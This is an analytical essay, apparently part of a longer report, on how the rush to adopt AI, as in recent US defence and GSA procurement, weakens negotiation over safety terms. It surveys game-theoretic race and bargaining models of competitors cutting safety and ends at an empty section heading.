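# Early adoption pressure and the weakening of safety bargaining in technology races

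## What safety terms are, who bargains over them, and why adopters do not wait

In December 2025 the US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a generative AI platform, to all its service members, civilian staff and contractors (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). A month later the department, now called the Department of War, ordered its buyers to put an "any lawful use" clause into contracts for AI services, which lets the buyer use a system for any legal purpose (Department of War, 2026). In February 2026 the department had a public dispute over this demand with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

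Outside the armed forces, governments and companies also often start using AI before they settle who may restrict, test, inspect or switch it off, and who pays when it does harm. Safety bargaining is the negotiation over these terms between buyers, suppliers, regulators or rival states. This raises the question of why adopters do not wait for the bargaining to finish, and the harder question of whether their haste weakens the people who want such terms.

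An AI-managed system is one in which AI software makes or directs operational decisions, such as planning, targeting support, purchasing or software maintenance, and people at most supervise. A supply office runs such a system if its software places the orders while a clerk glances at the totals, but an officer who has a chatbot tidy a memo does not. The GenAI.mil tasks that Arroyo mentions, writing documents and doing research, also fall outside the definition. However, the department's plans include AI-managed systems. One project is to develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, for work that runs from planning a campaign to striking a target.

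Adoption means putting a system into routine use, as distinct from developing it or trying it out. An organisation that abandons a trial loses little more than what it spent on the trial. After adoption, it faces switching costs, the costs of replacing a system or supplier already in use. These can grow until the organisation keeps the system even when a better one is on sale, which is called lock-in.

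A safety term is a binding condition on a system's use, testing, monitoring, withdrawal or liability, imposed by a contract, law, licence or treaty. A developer's public pledge is not a safety term, because the developer can rewrite it on its own and nobody else can hold the developer to it.

Bargaining power is a party's ability to get the terms it wants. It depends heavily on each party's outside option, which is the best it can do if the negotiation fails. For example, a buyer with three other willing suppliers can ask for a lot because it can buy elsewhere.

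### Kinds of safety term

Most safety terms belong to one of five kinds.

- Usage restriction, a supplier's contractual ban on certain uses of its product: a developer forbids customers to build fully autonomous weapons on its model.
- Testing before use: a ministry accepts a planning tool only after its own engineers have tried it on past operations.
- Monitoring and access for inspectors: an outside auditor may read the logs of what the system did and who told it to.
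- The right to withdraw or switch off: a bank may shut down a purchasing agent at once, without a penalty.
- Liability: the supplier pays if its maintenance software wipes the customer's records.

The strictest form of testing before use is pre-market approval, a legal rule that a product may not be used until an authority has accepted the evidence of its safety. Testing takes time, so haste threatens it more directly than it threatens other safety terms. In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, Gledhill objected that a US defence policy bill would roll back testing requirements, along with rules that make contractors disclose their costs, just as the military was speeding up its use of AI.

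The right to withdraw is clumsy in practice, although it sounds like the strongest safety term. Tillipman (2026), a specialist in government procurement law, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that a supplier who terminates a contract must pull out the whole product, and by then the use it objected to has already happened. Litigation is even slower. Under ordinary US federal contracts, a contractor must usually keep performing during a dispute and seek relief later, mostly in money.

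OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says that under its own agreement with the Defense Department it runs classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers) and can check for itself that its limits hold. Tillipman acknowledges that such controls may stop a forbidden use at the moment someone attempts it, which contract wording cannot do. She also points out that the published terms do not make clear which provision takes precedence if the screening blocks something that an "any lawful use" clause permits.

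### Four negotiations

Public argument about AI safety terms tends to run together four negotiations in which different parties want different things.

A buyer may ask a supplier for assurances. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US federal government, has drafted a standard clause on how suppliers of large language models must safeguard government data, described in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) urges governments to use their position as buyers deliberately. It argues that a purchase contract can influence how engineers design a weapon, whereas a legal review settles only whether a state may use it.

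Sometimes the seller wants a safety term to limit what the buyer does. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic, which he heads, had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons in its contracts with the department. An "any lawful use" clause removes such restrictions. Defense One (2026) explained that under this clause, a military use of AI need only meet the legal standard that the department applies to force in general.

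A regulator may set conditions for both buyer and supplier. Lobbying and consultation are forms of bargaining too, but the resulting rules bind people who never signed an agreement. Tillipman's main complaint is that in American military AI, contracts now settle questions that statutes should. The buyer and supplier decide questions of surveillance and autonomous weapons without public deliberation, and can amend the terms whenever they like. The Defense Department is the federal government's largest buyer of technology, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) argues that its requirements can become de facto rules well beyond military systems.

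Finally, rival states may limit each other by treaty. No court can compel either of them, so each must use inspectors or its own intelligence services to check that the other is complying, and each can build more if the treaty fails.

Early adoption can make a safety term harder or easier to obtain, depending on which party wants it. Suppose a hospital puts triage software into daily use before it has agreed with the supplier on access for outside auditors. A year later the staff know no other way of working, the hospital's alternatives to the supplier have become worse, and the supplier can refuse the auditors with little fear of losing the customer. But if the supplier wants to forbid the hospital from using the software to turn away patients who cannot pay, the same dependence helps the supplier obtain that safety term.

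If a regulator steps in after a hospital has used a system for a year, the hospital and its supplier both have reason to fight a withdrawal order, but the regulator also has a year of accident records that it could not have had earlier. Early adoption has an equally ambiguous effect on bargaining between states. A state that has already fielded a system has more to give up, but it also has something to trade.

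The parties' legal position can matter as much as dependence. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), also by Tillipman, shows that the US government buys AI through several routes, each of which divides rights and leverage differently. A developer that contracts directly with the government is in a different position from one whose model is part of another contractor's platform, because the second developer's terms may bind only that contractor. A state also has powers that no hospital has. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders had come to rely on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the government would use its powers to keep the model until it had a replacement. A claim that early adoption "weakens safety bargaining" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which party loses power and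 what term that party wanted.

### Why adopters do not wait

The simplest reason adopters do not wait is that they expect a tool to save money or improve their work, so they want it soon whatever anyone else does. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) promised a more efficient and "battle-ready" organisation, and officials told FedScoop (2026) that OneGov, GSA's programme of government-wide technology deals, had saved more than a billion dollars. These claims come from people who run the programmes, but believing them would explain the decision to adopt whether or not the savings are real.

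The other reasons involve adoption pressure, meaning any disadvantage, real or feared, that an organisation expects from adopting later than others. The best-known of these reasons is fear of a rival's lead. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said at the launch of GenAI.mil that there was "no prize for second place". This fear can drive adoption even when the benefit is doubtful, because the adopter only has to believe that the rival may be right about the technology.

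Managers within an organisation also face pressure to adopt AI early when contracts and budgets reward its use. The Defense Department, for example, now considers measured use of AI when deciding which projects to fund, so a manager who waits for better safety terms risks losing funds to one who does not.

Suppliers also offer low introductory prices. GSA (2025) announced in August that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for one dollar, and later that month GSA (2025) offered Google's Gemini at 47 cents per agency. The next agreement with OpenAI, which GSA expected to take effect on 1 October 2026, charges by usage, at half price, for 27 months. An agency that took the first offer therefore starts paying by usage after its staff have become used to the product. This does not automatically lock the agency in. Anthropic made a similar offer for Claude, so an agency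 could have held all three products for less than three dollars. A buyer who has tried three suppliers has better alternatives than one who knows only one.

Imitation is the least deliberate reason adopters do not wait. An organisation that cannot judge a new technology may take adoption by others as evidence that it works, but this is weak evidence if many of them were also imitating. Superiors can also order imitation. The department told each of its branches to pick at least three projects that would quickly follow its leading AI projects.

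People who defend speed would object that a list like this makes adoption sound like a weakness of character, when delay also harms people. An army that waits a year for a better-tested planning tool fights that year with a slower one, and may lose soldiers it could have saved. A slow agency wastes public money, and a slow state may face an enemy that did not wait. Hegseth wrote in his January directive that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Michael thinks the department has historically used too little AI, and if he is right, waiting prolongs that mistake.

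This is a serious argument, but it is stronger against a year of tests, which delays adoption by a year, than against a ban on one use, which may cause no delay. Amodei, who also wants the armed forces to adopt AI, wrote that to his company's knowledge its two exceptions had not held adoption back, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. The department could reply that a supplier that enforces its own limits might disable a system in the middle of an operation, which is a problem of control more than delay. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed that risk.

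### What would count as weakened bargaining

Bargaining has weakened when a party that wants a safety term gets less than it would have if adoption had come later. The loss can take four forms.

The parties may drop the term, as when a supplier deletes a usage restriction to keep a customer. They may postpone it by agreeing to retrofit the safeguard after deployment. This does little harm beyond the risk run in the meantime if the retrofit arrives on time, but repeated delays amount to a refusal. The parties may also keep the term but make it unenforceable. Tillipman reads OpenAI's agreement this way because it defines its limits by laws and policies that the government itself interprets.

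Sometimes nobody asks for the safety term at all. This form of weakened bargaining is the hardest to detect, since a request that no one made leaves no record, and it can have ordinary causes. Tillipman's *Governance as a "Blocker"* describes a federal purchasing workforce that has shrunk through retirements, buyouts and job cuts while gaining more power to waive requirements. Overworked officials may not think to ask. The best check is to compare contracts signed in a hurry with similar ones that were not.

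Evidence against the claim that early adoption weakens safety bargaining would include early adopters who get terms as good as those of late adopters, and terms that become stricter after use exposes faults. GSA's draft AI procurement clause offers partial evidence of this kind. The March 2026 version required suppliers to grant an irrevocable licence for "any lawful Government purpose". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) objected to that requirement. GSA had dropped the licence by June, according to Crowell & Moring, although the government was adopting AI as fast as before. This left suppliers more room to restrict how their products are used. But the same redraft also capped suppliers' liability for decommissioning and exempted trade secrets from what they must document, which gave the government less recourse and less to inspect.

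An account of a lost safety term also has to show what caused the loss. Hegseth demanded the "any lawful use" clause in a passage that rejects "utopian idealism" about responsible AI, and an official with those convictions might have demanded it even without a race. Blaming early adoption requires showing that adoption came first and that it changed what one of the parties stood to lose by walking away.

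### Races to develop and races to adopt

The word "race" can refer to two contests. In a race to develop, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier developers, compete to build the next one first. In a race to adopt, users compete to put existing models into routine use. A country can lead in one and trail in the other. Hegseth's directive mostly concerns the race to adopt, because it takes the private sector's models as given and treats "adoption rates" as a decisive variable.

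The race among developers tempts them to cut their own testing before release, while adopters racing each other are tempted to sign before the terms are settled. Each race can intensify the other, because impatient buyers reward the developer who releases first and asks the least of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that he expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted. But slowing one race does not necessarily slow the other. If every developer stopped training new models, buyers could still deploy the ones they have on the terms they had already accepted.

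## Race models of when competitors cut safety

A developer that cuts testing to release sooner puts its own future at risk as well as everyone else's. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what its rivals do, so economists and political scientists have studied it with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. Their models are useful for identifying assumptions that are enough to make careful competitors reckless, not for forecasting what a particular company will do. Anyone who doubts a model's conclusion can look for the assumption that is wrong.

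### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which it cannot change during the race, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

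A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e is the team's enmity, meaning how much it dislikes a rival's safe win. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by D. Once the leader has chosen s, the laggard can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it, because the leader's system works with probability s and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. Or it can undercut. To overtake, it has to make up the whole gap by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must fall below s − D, and winning is worth at most that much. The laggard therefore has no reason to undercut if

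s − D ≤ s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

s = min(1, D/e).

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The laggard's payoff is 0.2 if it accepts defeat and at most 0.2 if it undercuts the leader on safety, so it does not undercut. At the same enmity, a lead of 0.4 gives s = 0.8 and a 20% chance of disaster, and with a lead of 0.5 or more the leader takes every precaution.

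Armstrong and colleagues give a one-line reason for the D/e result, and the inequality above supplies the missing step. A more general model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, yields the same formula as a limiting case. It also gives the laggard's safety level, which is 1 − e times the leader's. In the example with a lead of 0.2, the laggard sets its safety at 0.2, which makes the two scores equal, so the leader would lose if it added any precaution. The laggard therefore never wins, but the leader stays at 0.4 because the laggard is willing to take that risk.

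This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Both teams would still prefer something else. If they could bind themselves to complete safety, the leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.5. But a mere promise would not hold, because against a leader at complete safety the laggard could win by dropping just below 0.8, and nearly 0.8 is better than 0.5. In this model, then, both teams have reason to want a safety term, and the difficulty is to enforce it. (The teams here are also perfect calculators. How people actually play such a race is a matter for laboratory tests.)

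### More teams and more information

The size of the lead depends on chance, so Armstrong and colleagues find the average risk by drawing each team's capability uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters a lot and skimping on precautions matters little. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's.

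The case of complete ignorance is the easiest to solve. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But if it would have won anyway, its risk of disaster is now higher by ε. Its chance of winning against n − 1 equal teams is 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that exceeds 1. More teams (n) and more enmity (e) both reduce safety.

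With enmity at 1 and μ at 2, the formulas for the three cases give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and when they know everyone's. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many competitors.

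In the model, risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, a result that surprised the authors. A team that learns it is nearly level with a rival has a strong reason to skimp on safety, whereas a team without that information has to weigh a small gain in its odds of winning against a certain increase in risk. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on enmity and on μ. When both are low, full knowledge can be the safer of the two.

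Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team may not know its own capability. They argue that AI researchers know what staff and money they have but not how hard the problem is. That argument was fair in 2013, but it fits today's frontier developers less well, because they publish test scores that compare their models with their rivals'.

### Leaders, laggards and luck

In that model the best score wins for certain, which is a lot to assume about research. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. Their two states each have a performance level k, again capability minus safety, and state 1 wins with probability

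exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. A competitor with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, and more than 99% of the time if m is 50. Risk generally increases with decisiveness, because competitors have more reason to give up safety for a lead when that lead is likely to win the race.

Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous. Such knowledge leads states that are far apart to compete less, and states that are close to cut their precautions drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in decisive races, where success closely follows effort. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous when decisiveness (m) reaches 6, at which point a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about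 65% of the time. The warning about too much information therefore depends on how closely success follows effort, which nobody has measured for AI.

In a further version of the model, both states run hazardous tests, so the loser's precautions matter too. Safety then falls again, because each state's precautions slow only that state but benefit both.

The historical cases are suggestive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, and they spent heavily and pressed on despite one physicist's fear that a test might ignite the atmosphere. That fits the idea that certainty about the route makes people less careful, though the war had also become far more urgent for the United States by then. The missile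 example is weaker. In 1957 American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and they built missiles quickly, but that speed is weak evidence of how much safety anyone gave up.

In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), competitors can wait before using a technology. Two states learn about the technology in steps, from level 1 to level 3, where they have mastered it and can no longer cause a disaster. In each period, a state can keep learning or use the technology, choosing either the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one it understands better. A disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1. The paper gives the accidental escalation of a crisis and uncontrolled proliferation as examples of dangers that both sides share.

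In the two-team model, a close race is the most dangerous kind when everyone's capability is known. Stafford and colleagues find the same when enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak to win by gambling, but not when enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable. In that case, a state at level 1 that expects to lose may use the best technology it has, although it hardly understands it, because waiting means defeat. If it catches up to level 2, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the danger falls. The leader may also move early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

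The models disagree because they differ in what the laggard can do. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader always wins, so the laggard may threaten to launch recklessly but never does. Here the laggard can launch. For a range of settings, the outcome depends on the product of enmity and how well the less advanced technology works. Above a threshold, a gap between the states is more dangerous than a tie. Below it, a tie is more dangerous, and if the product is very small, nobody uses the technology before mastering it.

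Stafford and colleagues warn outsiders against helping every laggard catch up, since a laggard with no chance of winning is harmless until help makes it a capable competitor. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a more careful bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Such a bargain can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer.

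### When safer technology invites more risk

Safety research makes any given choice less dangerous, but people may respond by taking more risks, an effect known as risk compensation. For example, drivers who trust their brakes may drive faster. Stafford and colleagues find the same effect among the racing states in their model.

In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a step ahead of the other. If a state that uses its most powerful version has slightly more than a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both can wait, and if the laggard catches up they use only the weaker version. If engineers reduce that chance to just under 17%, the only remaining equilibrium is one in which both states use the most powerful version at every stage. The overall chance of disaster, calculated from the example's settings, rises from about 4% to about 18%.

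Further safety improvements do help once both sides are already using the riskiest version, because they can't lead either side to choose a riskier one, so every reduction in that version's danger fully reduces the overall risk. For the same reason, safety research is more likely to help between bitter enemies than between mild rivals. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back a small improvement until they have a large one, or work on the safety of a less powerful version so that states choose it instead. They do not suggest that safety research is generally harmful, and the example would not support that.

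The size of the effect is partly an artefact of the model. States in it choose among a few fixed levels, so their behaviour jumps, whereas a real ministry could tighten its precautions gradually. The direction of the effect is harder to dismiss, because a buyer who hears that a system has become safer has a reason to use it for more dangerous work. A test result may therefore lead to more dangerous use if it is not tied to a usage restriction.

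### Three labs, eighteen months

Recent models have shifted their focus from states to frontier AI developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed numbers. In its model, three labs decide what share of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. The race spans a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, while arriving early improves a lab's odds of a commercial prize.

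Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. If all labs follow a common rule, the answer is simply the monthly discount rate r, the value they lose by waiting. For a lab that races against N − 1 others it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of what is at stake for the industry and κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning. The factor N appears because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. With Gan's numbers a racing lab wants a reduction in hazard of 8.3% for a month's delay, and labs under a common rule want 0.25%.

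In the model, racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the probability is 5.8%. Requiring every lab to also devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers it to 4.1%. If only one lab slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only partly, and the probability is 57%. A voluntary promise therefore does little in the model, and Gan expects the same of the White House accord of September 2026, which does not limit speed.

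Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated only the 69 months and the 5.8% from them. The common rule is close to a ban, since it leaves 0.06% of computing power for capability research. A rule that may delay arrival by at most a year still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

The claim that the contest for the prize causes most of the racing deserves even more caution. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then adjusted κ, the strength of the contest, until the model produced the corresponding speed. Impatience and each lab's disregard for the danger it imposes on others could explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 percentage points, so the rest was attributed to the contest because the model had no other explanation for it. Gan acknowledges that the contest's large share is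 therefore partly a result of how the model was fitted.

The share also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes 39%. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the figures are 69% and 20%. If the danger is below about 12%, the method fails, because no value of κ makes the labs race at the assumed speed. A more modest point still holds, which is that a lab that bears a third of the danger and keeps all of its lead will go faster than the group would like.

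In Gan's main version, adding labs raises the probability of catastrophe. With κ fixed, it is 53% for two racing labs and 81% for four or five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result through a different mechanism. In its model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. This can be rational for a firm that expects a rival to reach AGI anyway. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but whether it makes the race more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

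### Reasons to expect restraint

In the model so far, a team can punish a careless competitor only by winning. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) discuss other forces that might punish carelessness. Customers may avoid a developer whose products fail, courts may make it pay for the harm, and regulators may fine it or keep its product off the market. If a careless victory in the two-team model cost the laggard a further 0.1 in damages and lost customers, undercutting would be worth at most s − D − 0.1, and the leader in the first example could raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.6.

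These forces work best on frequent, traceable harms, such as data leaks, and poorly on a disaster too large for any company to pay for. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), Askell and colleagues thought firms might still cut corners on costly standards, and did not expect existing competition law to restrain them on its own. Bova and colleagues also describe the evolutionary models of Han and colleagues, in which firms learn from one another instead of calculating the best move. Without policy incentives, these firms still ignore safety norms too often in the hope of beating their rivals, so the models' pessimistic results do not depend on assuming perfect rationality.

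Competitors could also agree to make losing less painful. Bova and colleagues extend the model of Armstrong and colleagues with a windfall clause, which commits the winner to giving part of any enormous profit to good causes. Suppose the winner must give away half, and the loser minds such a donation only 20% as much as a disaster. The clause then reduces the effective enmity from 0.5 to about 0.28, and a leader who is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.72 instead of 0.4. The clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so no competitor is bound by it alone. Firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. However, a winner powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings might refuse to pay, which Bova and colleagues admit is a serious worry.

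If firms fear a technology enough, they may stop racing even without an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good, and the risk grows as the leading firm gets further above it.

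Fudenberg and Koh mainly study equilibria in which firms respond to their current positions and not to past behavior. If the danger is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. If it is high, tied firms advance at the speed of safety progress, and a firm that gets ahead eventually pauses. In between, both outcomes are possible. Negotiation can matter most in this middle range, because each firm will hold back if it expects the other to and race otherwise. The model counts only the firms' lost profits, so restraint would be easier for executives who also cared about the rest of humanity.

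Fear can sustain restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but not in Armstrong and colleagues' two-team race, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other. A firm that speeds up can expect its rival to follow, whereas Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once. This difference also explains their opposite advice on information. Learning that a rival is close encourages a team with a single choice to gamble, but seeing what a rival is currently doing makes mutual restraint possible. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that breaks the restraint can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

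The comforting result holds only if the firms come to believe, before they have gone too far, that the danger is high. Theorists also disagree about whether great danger leads to restraint. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that the United States and China are increasing their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in global catastrophe, and models this as a race to pre-empt the other side.

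### What the models leave out

All of these models assume that safety slows developers down, at least at some point. In the two-team race, this assumption is part of the definition of a score. If precautions sometimes help a developer, because a reliable system needs fewer repairs or sells better, the leader can take them without giving the laggard a chance to catch up. Stafford and colleagues concede that the best design for winning may also be the safest in some respects, and claim only that conflicts between winning and safety are common enough to study. Finding out how common they are requires evidence about particular safety terms and the delays they cause, which a model cannot provide.

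Most of the models also deal with races to develop a technology, and their results are hard to apply to races to adopt one. A hospital that adopts triage software a year after its neighbour still gets most of the benefit, so the prize for being first is smaller than in a race to build a decisive weapon. The model by Stafford and colleagues comes closest to an adoption race, because its states decide when to use a technology. But each state builds the technology itself, so it has no supplier that could refuse a dangerous application or on which it could come to depend.

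In Gan's model, labs use 45% of their computing power to serve customers while they race, but this service brings in no revenue that affects the labs' choices. Customers therefore cannot reward a lab for accepting an audit or leave one that refuses.

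## Bargaining models of how adoption shifts power over safety terms

Bargaining models, unlike the race models, include customers who can refuse to sign. In these models, two parties would both gain from a deal but disagree about its terms, and each can hold out or leave. Early adoption can shift power between them by making one of them impatient, making it harder to leave, or making the other's promises hard to believe.

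### Impatience

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of impatience in 1982. As Ray (2006) presents it in *Binding Agreements I*, two people divide a cake of size 1, which stands for everything they gain from a deal. They take turns proposing a division until one accepts the other's proposal. Each rejection delays the deal by a round, and a share received one round later is worth only a fraction d of the same share now. If d is 0.95, a share loses 5% of its value with each round of waiting.

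Let x be what party 1 keeps when it proposes, and y what party 2 keeps when it proposes. Party 1 has to offer just enough that party 2 would not prefer to wait and make its own proposal, so 1 − x = d₂y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = d₁x. Together the two equations give

x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂).

When both parties have a discount factor d of 0.95, the first proposer gets about 51%, and the excess over half comes from going first. Suppose the proposer is a hospital buying triage software while its neighbours are already adopting theirs, so its d falls to 0.80. Its share drops to about 21%. The parties still agree in the first round without any threats, so an outsider would see a quick and friendly deal even though the impatient side had already given way.

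The split depends only on the parties' relative impatience. If rival suppliers are competing for the same hospital and the supplier's d also falls to 0.80, the hospital's share recovers to about 56%. A race therefore weakens whichever side is racing, whether buyers or suppliers. The model predicts only each party's share of the total gain. A hospital in a hurry might pay a higher price and keep its auditors, so impatience alone does not show that it will give up the safety term.

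*An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* reports that when players had unequal discount factors, learning and fairness influenced the outcome alongside rational calculation, and that a bias towards refusing unequal offers helped explain the results. A split of 79 to 21 would therefore probably meet more resistance in practice than the formula predicts.

The formula also assumes that the parties get nothing until they agree, which stops being true once a system is in use. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the parties earn payoffs while they disagree, and found that the model can then have several equilibria instead of one. Even without a single forecast, adoption clearly changes who is hurt by delay. Delay hurts the hospital that wants the software before adoption, but afterwards the hospital and its supplier can go on as they are, and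 delay hurts whoever still wants a safety term, such as a regulator asking for access to the logs.

### Lock-in and hold-up

After adoption, staff learn the system and engineers connect it to the hospital's records. Much of that investment would be worthless with another supplier. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, studied how a business partner can exploit such an investment. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, later described the subject of that work as the "hold-up" potential that firm-specific investments create. The partner can try to capture the quasi-rent, which is roughly the investment's value in this relationship minus its value elsewhere. Oliver Williamson, who developed a similar theory in the 1970s, stressed that a buyer who once chose among many bidders may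 later be dealing with only one.

Suppose a system is worth 100 to a hospital if outside auditors have access to it, and the best rival system is worth 80, after subtracting the price of each. If the auditors' access is worth v to the hospital, the system is worth 100 − v when the supplier refuses them. Before adoption, the hospital will choose the rival if v is more than 20. If switching after adoption costs 50, the rival is then worth only 30, and the hospital will switch only if v is more than 70.

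A term worth 40 lies between the two thresholds. Before adoption, the hospital can credibly threaten to leave over it, because switching to the rival is worth 80 and staying without auditors is worth only 60. A year later, staying without auditors is still worth 60 but switching is worth only 30, so the threat is no longer credible.

The hospital might still buy audit access. If access costs the supplier 10 and is worth 40 to the hospital, any payment between 10 and 40 makes both better off, and lock-in has changed only who pays for the auditors. But suppose the audit is worth 5 to the hospital and 35 to its patients. The hospital will not pay 10 for it, and would not have rejected the deal over it before adoption. Early adoption therefore has not weakened the hospital's bargaining for its patients' safety, and protecting them requires a regulator.

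The same numbers apply to a usage restriction. A ban on a use worth 40 to the hospital would send it to the rival before adoption, but the hospital would accept the same ban after adoption.

A buyer who can foresee all this has reason to insist on its terms before signing. Klein and colleagues treat enforceable contracts as one protection against later opportunism, and common ownership of both sides of the transaction as another. For a government, common ownership would mean building its own model. A buyer can also ask for compensation in advance, and the one-dollar offers to US agencies may partly be such compensation.

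No contract covers everything. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define ownership as the purchase of residual rights, or control over whatever the contract does not list. These rights matter a good deal for AI models because users keep finding new uses for the models. The supplier can refuse a new use if the contract lists what is permitted, but the buyer can go ahead if it lists what is forbidden. An "any lawful use" clause lets the buyer go ahead in most such cases.

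Lock-in can also affect a buyer who has adopted nothing. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In a simplified version, half of all buyers prefer system A by 10 points and half prefer B by 10, they arrive in random order, and each adoption makes a system one point better for everyone. If chance puts A more than 10 adoptions ahead, buyers who prefer B also choose A, and A's lead only grows from then on. Railways have a similar reason to adopt the same track gauge as one another, according to *Path Dependence*, because a gauge is worth more to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it.

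If the rest of the market moves in this way and the rival system's value falls from 80 to 60, the hospital's threshold rises from 20 to 40 before it has signed anything, so waiting does not by itself preserve a buyer's power. Arthur also finds that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily dislodge the winner, so a regulator may struggle to favour a safer system later. Some economists explain the dominance of one family of nuclear reactors by this kind of lock-in. Arthur's model shows that an inferior technology can win, but it does not estimate how often one does.

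### Promises to settle terms later

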